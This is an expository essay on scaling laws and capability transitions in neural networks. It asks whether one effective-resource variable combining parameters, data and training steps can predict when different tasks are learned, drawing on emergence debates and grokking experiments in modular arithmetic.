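# Whether one scaling variable can predict when AI systems gain capabilities across different tasks

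## Scaling laws, capability transitions and the question

Scaling laws are empirical formulas that relate a neural network's error to the resources used to train it. Companies that build language models, which predict text one piece at a time, use these formulas to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat. The formulas describe average error over a large body of text and do not directly give performance on a particular task, such as adding two numbers or answering an exam question. Some tasks show a capability transition, in which performance stays near chance across a wide range of resources and then rises to reliable success across a narrow one. Similar transitions occur in very small networks that learn arithmetic, which experimenters can train many times.

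### Resources and the loss law

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, and N is the number of parameters. A language model learns from tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and D is the number of tokens it processes in training. At each training step, a program runs a batch of examples through the network, measures the error and changes the parameters slightly to reduce it. T is the number of steps. Compute, C, is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) that training requires. For the standard language model design, C is roughly 6ND.

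D means different things in large and small experiments. Developers usually train a large language model on less text than they have collected, so nearly every token is new and D is just T multiplied by the batch size. Small arithmetic experiments repeat the same few thousand examples. There, D is the number of distinct examples, which the experimenter can vary without changing T.

Scaling laws track a measure of error called the loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. The pretraining loss is the average over text outside the training set. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gave an early formula in which this loss falls as a power of compute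 alone, with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated the contributions of size and data. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this law to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training. E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Doubling N multiplies the first term by 2^−α, and doubling D multiplies the second by 2^−β.

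The published values of the constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2085 and β = 0.366. With these values, doubling either resource cuts its own penalty by a little over a fifth.

DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same training compute, but Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Under the corrected law, the size penalty is 0.050 for Gopher and 0.082 for Chinchilla, and the data penalty is 0.132 for Gopher and 0.075 for Chinchilla. Adding E gives predicted losses of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. The losses are close because Chinchilla's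 extra data makes up for its fewer parameters, but no amount of data can bring the loss of a model with N parameters below E + A/N^α.

Extrapolation from such fits is less reliable than the simple formula makes it seem. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four sets of training runs from the literature, fitted the law in the usual way, and then looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute, the fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Predictions of abilities from extrapolated loss carry this uncertainty, in addition to any uncertainty about how loss relates to abilities.

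### Abrupt results on top of smooth loss

Loss averages over everything in the text, so a sudden gain on one narrow skill hardly changes it. OpenAI's GPT-3 family from 2020 is the standard example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% for the model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for the one with 13 billion and 80% for the one with 175 billion. Overall test loss declined steadily with size.

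Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and argued that nobody could therefore have predicted it by extending the smaller models' performance curve. The compute at which abilities appeared varied widely. Three-digit addition appeared in GPT-3 at about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs. Above-chance scores required about 3 × 10^23 FLOPs on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 2.5 × 10^24 on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

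Wei and colleagues wrote that these figures could change, since better data could make an ability emerge at a smaller scale, and that no single proxy captures all aspects of scale. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but rose above chance on MMLU at about the same compute, so a threshold stated only in parameters would have been wrong for one of the two models. Wei and colleagues suggested treating emergence as a function of many correlated variables, which leaves open whether those variables can be combined into one.

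### The scoring rule

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if every token is right, so a model can get steadily better at each token while its score stays close to zero.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) gives the chance of getting a whole task right as P = q^r, where r is the number of steps the task needs in a row and q is the chance of getting each step right given that the earlier ones were right. With 10 steps, raising q from 0.80 to 0.95 raises P from about 0.11 to 0.60.

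| Success per step (q) | 1-step task | 10-step task | 30-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

In this table, q rises smoothly, but someone who tests models only on the 30-step task sees almost no success until q passes 0.9, and then a steep climb. The 10-step task reaches even odds at q = 0.93 and the 30-step task at q = 0.98, so one smoothly improving quantity can produce transitions at different values for different tasks.

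Multiple-choice tests have a different kind of abrupt threshold. A model earns the point when it gives the correct option the highest probability, so raising that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 on a two-option question changes the score from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a continuous score improves with scale but the benchmark measures only how often it exceeds a cut-off.

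Schaeffer and colleagues tested their objection on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition problems. The curves became smooth when they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens instead of by exact match. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact match. Others had labelled a collection of abilities on BIG-Bench, a suite of over 200 tasks, as emergent, and more than 92% of these appeared under either exact match or multiple choice scoring. The simple formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is false and rely on the curves having roughly the right shape.

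### What continuous scores leave standing

Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the models' loss on the correct answer improved at sizes where accuracy did not. They doubted that scoring fully explained the sudden gains, because abilities also appeared suddenly on classification tasks, which don't require the model to get every part of a long answer right. Berti and colleagues object to the replacement score. If the correct sum is 9724 and the model answers 2724, it is off by 7,000, but the score counts only one wrong token. Exact match is the better measure for anyone who needs correct sums.

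Later experiments looked for transitions using continuous scores from the start. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on MMLU and a similar Chinese benchmark during training. Performance began to improve at the same pretraining loss whether measured by accuracy, the probability of the correct choice or the Brier score, a squared error on the predicted probabilities. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared networks that differed only in their random training seed. Their results on an addition task fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous error score. Berti and colleagues also report an experiment by Gu and colleagues on how models learn facts, in which validation loss itself showed sharp transitions as model size or the share of fact-rich text in the training data increased.

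On the other side, Sun and Wang analysed thousands of models on a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks, again according to Berti and colleagues. That result is weaker than it looks, since pooling models with different data and designs would blur a threshold that was sharp within each family. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not others, which seems right. The role of the metric matters less for forecasting than how strongly it is disputed would suggest, because a transition produced by the scoring rule still happens at some level of resources, and a forecaster still wants to know which level.

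The word "emergence" is also disputed. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) point out that in the study of complex systems, the word refers to a new, simpler description that predicts a system's behaviour without its microscopic details. Emergence in this sense need not be abrupt, and a jump on a benchmark is not enough to establish it. The term "capability transition" does not imply any such claim about the inside of the network.

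### Modular addition and grokking

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. With a modulus of 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6 and then start again, so 5 + 4 = 2, because 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2. All the possible sums fit in a table of 7 × 7 = 49 entries. An experimenter picks, say, 25 of them at random, trains a network on those, and tests it on the other 24. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol with no hint of its size or order. It can memorise the 25 training sums, but to fill in the other 24 it has to learn the pattern of the table.

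Researchers usually use a larger modulus, often 97, which gives 9,409 pairs. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), for example, used 1,882 of these pairs for training and the other 7,527 for testing. Guessing would be correct about 1% of the time.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on tables of this kind. In their best-known run, they trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. It was almost perfectly accurate on that half in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of success until 100,000 steps and reached near-perfect accuracy only at close to a million. They called this delayed generalisation grokking. They deliberately made this run an extreme case by switching off weight decay, a training setting that keeps pulling the parameters towards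 zero. Elsewhere in their experiments, weight decay more than halved the data a network needed, compared with most other interventions.

The delay depends on how much of the table is used for training. With plenty of data, accuracy on the training and held-out entries rises together and no grokking occurs, but with less data the delay grows quickly. For a network training on 25% to 30% of a table of permutations of five objects, removing one more percent of the data lengthened the median delay by 40 to 50%. Extra training steps can therefore make up for missing data, and later experiments have measured this trade-off more closely.

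The scoring objection applies less here than to long sums in language models. The answer is a single symbol, so r is 1 and there is no chain of steps that could turn slow progress into a jump. The loss on the unseen entries, a continuous measure, also doesn't improve steadily in the division run. It rises until about 100,000 steps and only then starts to fall. But grokking occurs during the training of one network, whereas the jumps that Wei and colleagues collected appear between finished models of different sizes. Zhao and Ren warn against conflating the two, and an account that covers both has to explain how training steps and model size trade off against each other.

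### One axis for many tasks

The question is whether parameters, data, steps and training settings combine into one number that determines when a network becomes able to do a task, and whether the same number works for tasks as different as modular addition, translation and object recognition. If so, different tasks would require different values of that number, but the formula for computing it would stay the same. Forecasters already use a partial attempt at such a number, called effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms.

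Forecasters have a practical reason to want a single variable that predicts when capabilities will appear. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that many of them took emergent abilities as a sign that forecasting was hopeless. Schaeffer and colleagues note the underlying worry that a larger model might acquire a dangerous skill without warning. The word-meaning test shows how a forecast can go wrong. GPT-3 scored no better than chance on it even at its largest size, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later passed the test with the same general architecture and more scale.

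A shared axis would let researchers do much of this prediction with cheap experiments. They could learn from thousands of small runs how data, model size and training time trade off against one another, find a new task's threshold with a few more runs, and estimate which planned model would cross it and when. Without a shared axis, each task needs its own series of models, and if every model researchers can afford to train still scores at chance on a task, there is no curve to extrapolate.

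## What a single effective-resource axis would mean

An effective resource, R, is a single number, computed from a training run's resources and settings, that is supposed to determine how well the trained network does a task. The simplest candidate is R = N^a D^b, where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and a and b are constants. Only the ratio b/a matters, because squaring R doubles both exponents but leaves every model in the same order. If b/a is 2, doubling the data helps as much as quadrupling the parameters.

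### Three claims of rising strength

**Claim 1 is that each task has its own R.** Success on translation depends on N and D only through one formula, and success on addition through another. On a chart of log N against log D, models with equal success on a task lie along parallel straight lines, and the exponent ratio sets their slope. The formula has to be simple and have few constants, because if R could be any function, a researcher could define it as the success rate itself, and the claim would be true of every task. A forecaster who has measured the formula for translation can tell whether a planned model with half the parameters and three times the data of an existing model will translate better or worse, but can't use that formula to predict how well it will add.

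**Claim 2 is that all tasks share one R.** The exponents a and b are the same for every task, but each task has its own threshold and its own curve of success against R. A forecaster can therefore measure the exponents on a task that small networks learn with little compute and use them for other tasks. For a new task, the forecaster only needs to train models of increasing size on a fixed amount of data. The resulting curve also gives the success of every other mix of parameters and data with an R in the same range. Abilities also appear in a fixed order. If the threshold is 10^18 for addition and 10^20 for translation, every training plan reaches addition first.

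**Claim 3 is that all tasks also share the shape of the curve.** Success on any task is F((log R − log R₀)/w), where F is the same function for all tasks, R₀ is the task's threshold and w is the width of its transition. Physicists call this universality. If the claim holds, a forecaster could predict a whole transition from its beginning. Suppose F is the logistic curve, a standard S-shape, and success on a task is 1% at R = 10^17 and 5% at 10^17.5. Success will then reach 50% at about 10^18.4 and 95% at about 10^19.3. Without claim 3, the same two measurements could belong to a curve that levels off at 10%.

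### Ties and rank reversals

Claim 2 can be tested directly by comparing two models that tie on one task. If R alone determines success on every task, and more of it always helps, those models have the same R and must tie on every other task. The test only works where scores are still rising with R, since two models that both score zero may have very different values of R.

A rank reversal is a more visible failure. Suppose success on task A depends on N·D and success on task B depends on N·D².

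| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 10^8 | 10^9 |
| Data (D) | 10^10 | 10^9.25 |
| N·D, for task A | 10^18 | 10^18.25 |
| N·D², for task B | 10^28 | 10^27.5 |

Model 2 leads on task A and model 1 leads on task B. If performance on both tasks rose with a single effective resource R, the first result would require model 2 to have the larger R, and the second would require model 1 to have it. No formula for R can meet both requirements, whether or not it is a product of powers.

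The choice of models affects whether a difference between the tasks is detectable. Model 2 has 10 times the parameters of model 1 and 5.6 times less data, so their order switches when the ratio of the data exponent to the parameter exponent passes 4/3. If task B depended on N·D^1.2, model 2 would lead on both tasks and the difference between the tasks would go unnoticed. A pair that ties on task A is more sensitive. A model with N = 10^9 and D = 10^9 ties with model 1 on that task, and any other exponent ratio for task B would break the tie, although a small difference in the ratio would produce only a small gap.

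Psychologists use the same reasoning, under the name state-trace analysis, to find out how many hidden variables lie behind people's scores. Applied to networks, it means plotting each model as a point, with its score on task A along one axis and its score on task B along the other. Titz (2025), in *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement*, gives the argument as one line of calculus. If both scores depend only on a hidden variable l and neither ever falls as l rises, then

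d(score B)/d(score A) = d(score B)/dl × dl/d(score A) ≥ 0

and all the points lie on a single curve that never falls. A point clearly off such a curve means that at least two variables are at work. The test needs no assumption about the shape of either task's curve.

Correlation is a poor substitute for this test. In an illustration with six points, Titz moves one point so that no single rising curve fits, and the correlation drops only from 0.96 to 0.89. Benchmark scores can therefore correlate strongly across models even if the benchmarks depend on different mixes of resources. Finding that more data improves one task and leaves another unchanged is also weak evidence for several dimensions. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* notes that such a dissociation is neither necessary nor sufficient for inferring them. The unchanged task may be on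 a flat part of its curve.

The rank reversal has a real counterpart in language models. For a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot. If all tasks shared one R, the split that gave the highest R would be best for every task. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, found that the best split depends on the skill. They corrected for the proportions of different kinds of text in the training data, and answering knowledge questions and writing code still scaled differently. The number of parameters that appeared best shifted by nearly 50% depending on the mix of skills in the text used to measure loss.

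This counts against an exact version of claim 2 for these two skills, but less strongly against an approximate version. The thresholds for the language tasks described earlier spanned a factor of more than 100 in compute, so a forecaster working at that scale could tolerate some error in the exchange rate between parameters and data.

### The identification problem

Most families of language models cannot test claim 2, because their developers increase parameters and data together. Chinchilla had 20 training tokens for each parameter. If every model in a family keeps that ratio, then D = 20N, and

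- N·D = 20N²
- N·D² = 400N³
- N^a D^b = 20^b N^(a+b)

Tasks A and B now both improve with N, and any two models rank in the same order on both. The wrong formula also fits perfectly. Along this line N·D equals 20 × (N·D²/400)^(2/3), so a researcher who plots success on task A against N·D² gets a clean curve, spread over 1.5 times as many orders of magnitude as the true one. Any positive a and b would fit equally well. The plot of one task's scores against the other's is a single rising curve, as it would be if claim 2 were true, but claim 2 is false in this example.

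Liu and Jia (2022), in *Multiple latent variables but functionally dependent output mappings*, met this kind of difficulty with human memory. They asked 49 Chinese students to memorise pictures of Asian faces, white faces and the fronts of cars, shown upright or upside down for between 0.1 and 5 seconds. When they plotted memory for one kind of picture against memory for another, a single rising curve fitted each of the three pairs. When they plotted memory for upright pictures against memory for inverted ones, the scores for cars separated from those for faces, and a statistical test rejected a single curve. They concluded that memory depended on at least two variables, which the first plots had hidden. Several variables can still produce a single curve if they depend on one another, or if both scores combine them in the same way. Liu and Jia attributed their single curves to the second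 cause. The first applies to models trained at D = 20N, because N determines D.

The remedy is to vary the ratio of data to parameters widely. If two models have the same N·D, but one has 10 tokens per parameter and the other has 40, their values of N·D² differ only by a factor of 2, which is easy to miss if the transition spans a factor of 100. With ratios of 1 and 1,000 tokens per parameter, the values differ by a factor of about 32.

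### Products, sums and bottlenecks

A product of powers is convenient, but the loss law has a different form, because it adds the size penalty, A/N^α, to the data penalty, B/D^β. The loss combines N and D into one number, so it is itself a candidate for R. Near any particular model a product of powers can imitate it, but the exponents of the imitation change from place to place. A small percentage increase in N reduces the total penalty in proportion to α times the size penalty, and the same increase in D reduces it in proportion to β times the data penalty. The local exponent ratio is therefore

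b/a = (β × data penalty)/(α × size penalty)

With the corrected constants, this ratio is about 2.8 at Gopher, which had many parameters for its amount of data, and slightly below 1 at Chinchilla. A researcher who fitted N^a D^b to models near Gopher and extrapolated to Chinchilla would predict that the total penalty falls from 0.182 to 0.138. The loss law gives 0.157 at Chinchilla, so the local fit would overstate the improvement by about three quarters.

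A product such as N^a D^b also lets parameters and data substitute for each other without limit, so a model with a billion parameters could match Chinchilla if it had enough data. Under the loss law it could not, because its size alone keeps its loss above 2.17, while Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97. A product also has no best split of compute between parameters and data. If N·D is fixed, N^a D^b rises without limit as the developer shifts compute towards whichever resource has the larger exponent. Developers do find a best split, so no product of powers can hold over the whole range.

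The other extreme is a bottleneck, R = min(N/N₀, D/D₀), in which only the scarcer resource counts. N₀ and D₀ are the amounts that together give R = 1. If N₀ is 10^8 and D₀ is 10^10, a model with 10^9 parameters and 10^10 tokens has R = 1. Doubling its parameters leaves R unchanged, while doubling its data raises R to 2. The loss law lies between the product and the bottleneck. It behaves almost like a bottleneck when one penalty is much larger than the other, and like a product when the two are similar.

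Bottlenecks can make different tasks appear to share an axis. If every model in an experiment is limited by data, success on every task rises with D and barely changes with N, so the models rank in the same order on every task, whatever the tasks' values of N₀ and D₀. The order may differ between tasks when data is plentiful, so a test of claim 2 has to include both models limited by parameters and models limited by data.

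### The sensitivity table

More generally, the question is how many dimensions are needed to describe how resources affect success on tasks. One way to answer it is with a table that has a row for each task and a column for each resource or setting. Each entry is the change in the log-odds of success per unit change in the natural logarithm of the resource. The odds are P/(1 − P), where P is the probability of success, so an entry of 1 means that doubling the resource doubles the odds, which would raise a 50% success rate to 67%. Log-odds keep the entries comparable for hard and easy tasks, because a rise from 1% to 2% equals a rise from 98% to 99% on that scale. For multiple-choice tests, a researcher would first subtract the score expected from guessing.

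The following values are for four imaginary tasks.

| Task | Parameters (N) | Data (D) | Steps (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| G | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| H | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

If all tasks share one R, each entry is the slope of the task's own curve multiplied by the sensitivity of log R to the resource. The rows can then differ in size but must have the same proportions, which means the table has rank 1. Tasks A and G fit this pattern, since G's row is twice A's. Task B breaks it because data counts twice as much as parameters for that task. H's row is the sum of A's and B's, so the whole table can be built from those two rows and has rank 2.

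Claim 2 requires rank 1 at every combination of resources. The proportions may change between combinations, as they do between Gopher and Chinchilla under the loss law, but they must change in the same way for all tasks. A table measured at only one combination cannot establish this, and it can mislead if most of the tasks are at zero there, because rows of zeros never raise the rank.

A table of rank 2 or 3 would still be valuable if it covered many tasks and settings. Suppose a forecaster knows the rows for A and B and has measured H only for parameters and data, at 2.0 and 3.0. Only the sum of the two known rows gives these values, so H's sensitivity to training steps must be 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, and the forecaster needs no experiment on steps. Such a table would be a low-dimensional law, similar to Krakauer and colleagues' example from physics, in which a few bulk quantities such as pressure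 replace the positions and speeds of all the molecules in a fluid.

A table with two columns can never have a rank above 2, so a finding of rank 2 means nothing unless the experiment varied at least three resources or settings. Measurement error also gives any real table the highest rank its size allows, so a researcher has to check whether the variation that a single row pattern leaves unexplained is larger than the error.

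### Data collapse

Claim 1 can be tested visually. When success is plotted against N for several values of D, each value of D gives a separate curve, further to the left when there is more data. If Claim 1 holds, plotting the same results against N^a D^b with the right exponents makes the curves fall on top of one another, which is called data collapse.

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, used a collapse to study how a threshold moves as a task grows. They trained small transformers on an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties. Each entity accepts only some of the properties; for example, a man can walk but a telephone cannot. Every batch was new text, so the number of training steps also measured how much data the networks had seen. The networks took longer to learn which descriptions suited which entities when the language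 had more properties. The transitions lined up when Lubana and colleagues divided the number of steps by the square root of the number of properties.

The theory that predicted the square root represents each entity and each property as a dot, with a line between two dots when the training text pairs them. At first the lines form small separate clusters. When the number of lines reaches roughly the square root of the product of the number of entities and the number of properties, a large connected cluster appears, and the neural network can infer pairings it has never seen. Physicists call this kind of transition percolation.

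For a second task, putting scrambled sentences back in order, the transitions lined up only when Lubana and colleagues divided the steps by the number of properties to the power 1.5. Quadrupling the number of properties would therefore double the training needed for the first task and multiply it by eight for the second. This is consistent with claim 2, which lets thresholds differ between tasks. The experiment could not measure an exponent ratio because it varied only one resource. The results do give reason for caution about fitted exponents, since Lubana and colleagues could not explain the value of 1.5, and it moved close to 2 when they doubled the number of entities. The exponent of 0.5 for the first task, which they had derived from theory, stayed the same.

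### Finite-size scaling

Physicists use a more demanding form of collapse for transitions that sharpen as a system grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* writes it for the abilities of networks as

success = F((λ − λc) s^(1/ν)) + a correction that shrinks as s^(−ω)

- λ is the variable that the experimenter turns up, such as the fraction of an addition table that the network trains on.
- λc is the critical value, where an infinitely large system would jump from failure to success.
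- s is the size of the system.
- ν sets how quickly the transition narrows, because its width is proportional to s^(−1/ν). If ν is 1, a system four times as large has a transition a quarter as wide. If ν is 2, the transition is half as wide.
- F is the common curve that all sizes follow.
- ω sets how quickly the correction disappears. Small systems can miss the common curve even when the law is right.

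If λ is log R, this resembles the formula in claim 3, except that a single exponent links the widths at all sizes instead of each task having its own width.

Whatever the value of ν, the expression in brackets is zero at λ = λc for every s. The formula therefore also predicts that, apart from the correction, the curves for all sizes cross at one point. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, looked for such a crossing in modular addition. They took the modulus as the size s and the fraction of the table used for training as λ. They did not use the network's width or parameter count as s because, they argued, changing these produces a different kind of model instead of a larger version of the same problem. The height of their measure, a statistic of the network's internal activity, can also depend on size, so they compared a ratio designed to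 cancel that effect. The curves for 13 prime moduli crossed near a training fraction of 0.39. A finer set of runs, which included larger moduli, moved the estimate to 0.42. This test would be hard to repeat for translation or object recognition, which have no obvious equivalent of the modulus.

### False collapse

Bi and colleagues also judged that their measurements were too coarse to extract exponents reliably from a collapse. Flexible rescaling makes a collapse easy to produce, because almost any two S-shaped curves will roughly coincide if a researcher can shift and stretch each one freely. For example, with the best shift and stretch, the logistic curve and the cumulative normal curve never differ by more than about 0.01. That difference is too small to detect on a test with 200 questions, where the standard error of a score near 50% is about 0.035. Reducing the error to 0.005 would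 take about 10,000 questions. A plot in which the transitions of many tasks lie on one curve is therefore weak evidence for claim 3 if each task had its own shift and stretch.

Shifting and stretching eight curves separately to make them match takes 16 adjustable constants. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) used only one. It examined bursts of activity in the gradients, which determine how training changes the parameters, in networks of eight sizes. Dividing burst size by network size raised to a single power brought all eight distributions close to one curve. With only one adjustable constant, this agreement is less likely to be accidental, but it concerns the bursts, not success on a task. Fitting the exponents on some settings and predicting the curves for the rest before measuring them would be an even better safeguard against accidental agreement.

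### Universality

Physicists have good evidence for universality in matter. A liquid and its vapour become indistinguishable at a critical temperature unrelated to the one at which certain magnets lose their magnetism, but the two transitions have the same exponents. Physicists explain this with the renormalisation group, a method in which they repeatedly average neighbouring parts of a system into blocks and track how the forces between the blocks change. Close to the transition, most differences between materials shrink at each step and only a few grow. Materials with the same values for the few growing quantities have the same exponents, even if their other details differ. The critical temperature does depend on those details, so even if universality held fully across tasks, forecasters would still have to measure each task's threshold.

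In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to grokking. They trained 30 networks of 500 hidden units on addition modulo 97. Hidden units have no positions, so Chen and colleagues placed strongly interacting units close together in a line, then merged neighbours in pairs. They calculated five exponents from how the interactions changed, and these agreed to within 1–10% with estimates taken directly from the training runs.

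That agreement supports the description of this one system, but evidence of universality would require a second task to give the same exponents. Chen and colleagues also summarised the whole table of interactions with two numbers, computed once for the original units and again for the merged ones. Their calculation could not have found more than two growing quantities, so it cannot show whether two are enough.

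## The evidence from modular arithmetic

A small network learns modular arithmetic in a few minutes on one processor, so researchers can vary data, size, training time and settings separately and repeat each combination many times. Their results are relevant to all three claims, although most come from experiments on addition alone.

### A formula for the time to generalise

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. They were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple design in which each layer of units feeds the next, with two hidden layers. Kataria varied four things:

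- D, the fraction of the table used for training, from 0.3 to 0.97
- H, the width of the network, which is the number of units in each hidden layer: 128, 256 or 512
- η, the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the parameters, from 0.001 to 0.03
- λ, which here stands for weight decay, from 0.1 to 3

With two tasks, this made 384 combinations. Each had one random seed and up to 150,000 training steps. Training broke down numerically in 28 runs, 59 runs never reached 95% accuracy on the unseen entries, and 297 did. For those 297, Kataria fitted the number of steps, T, that a network needed to pass 95%:

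T ∝ D^−2.04 λ^−0.64 η^−0.50 H^−0.27

Moving everything to one side turns this into an effective resource:

R = T · D^2.04 · λ^0.64 · η^0.50 · H^0.27

If the formula were exact, every network would pass 95% at the same value of R. Doubling the data multiplies R by 2^2.04, or about 4.1, so the network needs about a quarter as many steps. The other exponents give the change in each of the other variables that would have the same effect.

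| Change that cuts the time about 4.1-fold | Factor needed | Largest factor tested |
|---|---|---|
| More data | 2 | 3.2 |
| More weight decay | 9 | 30 |
| Higher learning rate | 17 | 30 |
| Greater width | 190 | 4 |

The figure for width is an extrapolation far beyond the experiment. The width exponent has a standard error of 0.10, and moving it by one standard error changes the factor of 190 to 46 or 4,100. A safer conclusion is that width had little effect between 128 and 512 units, where doubling it cut the number of steps by a factor of only 1.2. Each step also takes more compute in a wider network. Kataria estimates that total compute rises as H^1.73, so doubling the width more than triples the compute needed to generalise.

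### How well the formula fits

The formula accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of T. Kataria attributes only 1–2% to random initialisation, so most of the rest must come from a formula that is too simple or from settings that the experiment did not vary. The noise estimate is also uncertain. Kataria repeated ten combinations with five seeds each and reports a standard deviation of at most 18% of the mean, but the accompanying table includes a combination where it was 68%.

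Width is the weakest part of the fit. Its rank correlation with T is −0.08, compared with −0.52 for weight decay and −0.41 for data, so width barely predicts which runs generalised first. This is partly because width varied less than the other settings and so had less opportunity to affect T.

Kataria also fitted a version in which the effect of one setting can depend on another. This raised the explained share to 82%, and four of the six interactions were clearly different from zero. If the fit used natural logarithms, the data exponent changes by about 1.7 between the lowest and highest learning rates, and the width exponent by about 1.2. The width exponent averages only −0.27, so greater width would speed up generalisation at low learning rates and slow it down at high ones. The interaction term is positive in a formula for time, which means that wider networks gain less from a high learning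 rate, although Kataria describes them as gaining more. The exchange rate between data and width therefore depends on the training settings, and no single pair of exponents can express it.

The fit also omits the 59 runs that had not generalised by 150,000 steps. Fewer than 60% of runs generalised within that limit at a weight decay of 0.1, while nearly all did at 1.0 and above. Omitting the slowest runs at low weight decay makes the effect of weight decay look smaller than it is. To include them, Kataria fitted a survival model, which uses the fact that these runs would need more than 150,000 steps. The effects kept the same signs, but given two runs, the model identified the faster one only 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

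If R determined a network's accuracy, the exponents would not depend on the accuracy level used to define success. The data exponent is roughly the same at both levels tested, −2.15 at 85% accuracy and −1.88 at 99%. The width exponent changes proportionally more, from −0.28 to −0.19. Together, these changes raise the increase in width needed to match a doubling of data from about 200-fold to about 950-fold.

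The most useful test for a forecaster is predicting runs that were not used in the fit. Kataria left out all runs at one value of a setting, fitted the version with interactions to the rest, and predicted T for the missing runs. T ranged from a few hundred steps to over 100,000. Depending on the setting, the typical error was a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and one prediction in ten was off by a factor of at least 2.5 to 3.4. That is accurate enough to plan further experiments with similar networks.

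### The critical data fraction

Kataria's formula sets no minimum amount of data, since having less data only lengthens training. Bi and colleagues looked for a minimum and found that curves for different moduli crossed when the network trained on about 40% of the addition table. The curves show a statistic called the Binder cumulant.

For each modulus and data fraction, they trained 50 small transformers on the same examples with different random seeds. In each trained network, they measured m, which compares the variation in internal activity along its five strongest directions with the variation along all the others. A high m means that the network has organised its activity around a few patterns. They then computed

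U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

where ⟨ ⟩ is the average over the 50 networks. Doubling every m leaves U unchanged, so U describes only how unevenly the networks turned out. If all 50 have the same m, U is 2/3. If half have the same high value and the rest are at zero, U is 1/3. If only five have the high value, U is about −2.3. At a true critical point, networks learning tables of different sizes should turn out equally unevenly, and the curves of U should cross there.

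A second measurement, the susceptibility, is the variance of m across seeds multiplied by the number of seeds. It peaks near the transition, where chance has the most influence on the outcome. The peak keeps growing with the modulus if the transition becomes infinitely sharp in an infinitely large system, and levels off if the change is only gradual. Bi and colleagues fitted a formula with two constants to each case. For addition, the data were about 300 times more likely under the formula for a growing peak. This rules out only the levelling-off formula they tried, over moduli from 53 to 251. A peak that levels off at larger moduli would look the same in this range.

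They repeated the experiment for subtraction and multiplication.

| Operation | Critical data fraction | Spread of the crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.411 | 0.057 |
| Multiplication | 0.431 | 0.071 |
| Subtraction | 0.465 | 0.064 |

The value for addition differs slightly from the 0.39 reported earlier because Bi and colleagues used a different rule to select the crossings. The three fractions differ by less than the spread of the crossings within each operation. All three also lie between 0.40 and 0.50, two neighbouring points on the grid of data fractions, so their order depends on interpolation. The experiment shows that all three operations have a transition in the same region but can't establish that their thresholds differ.

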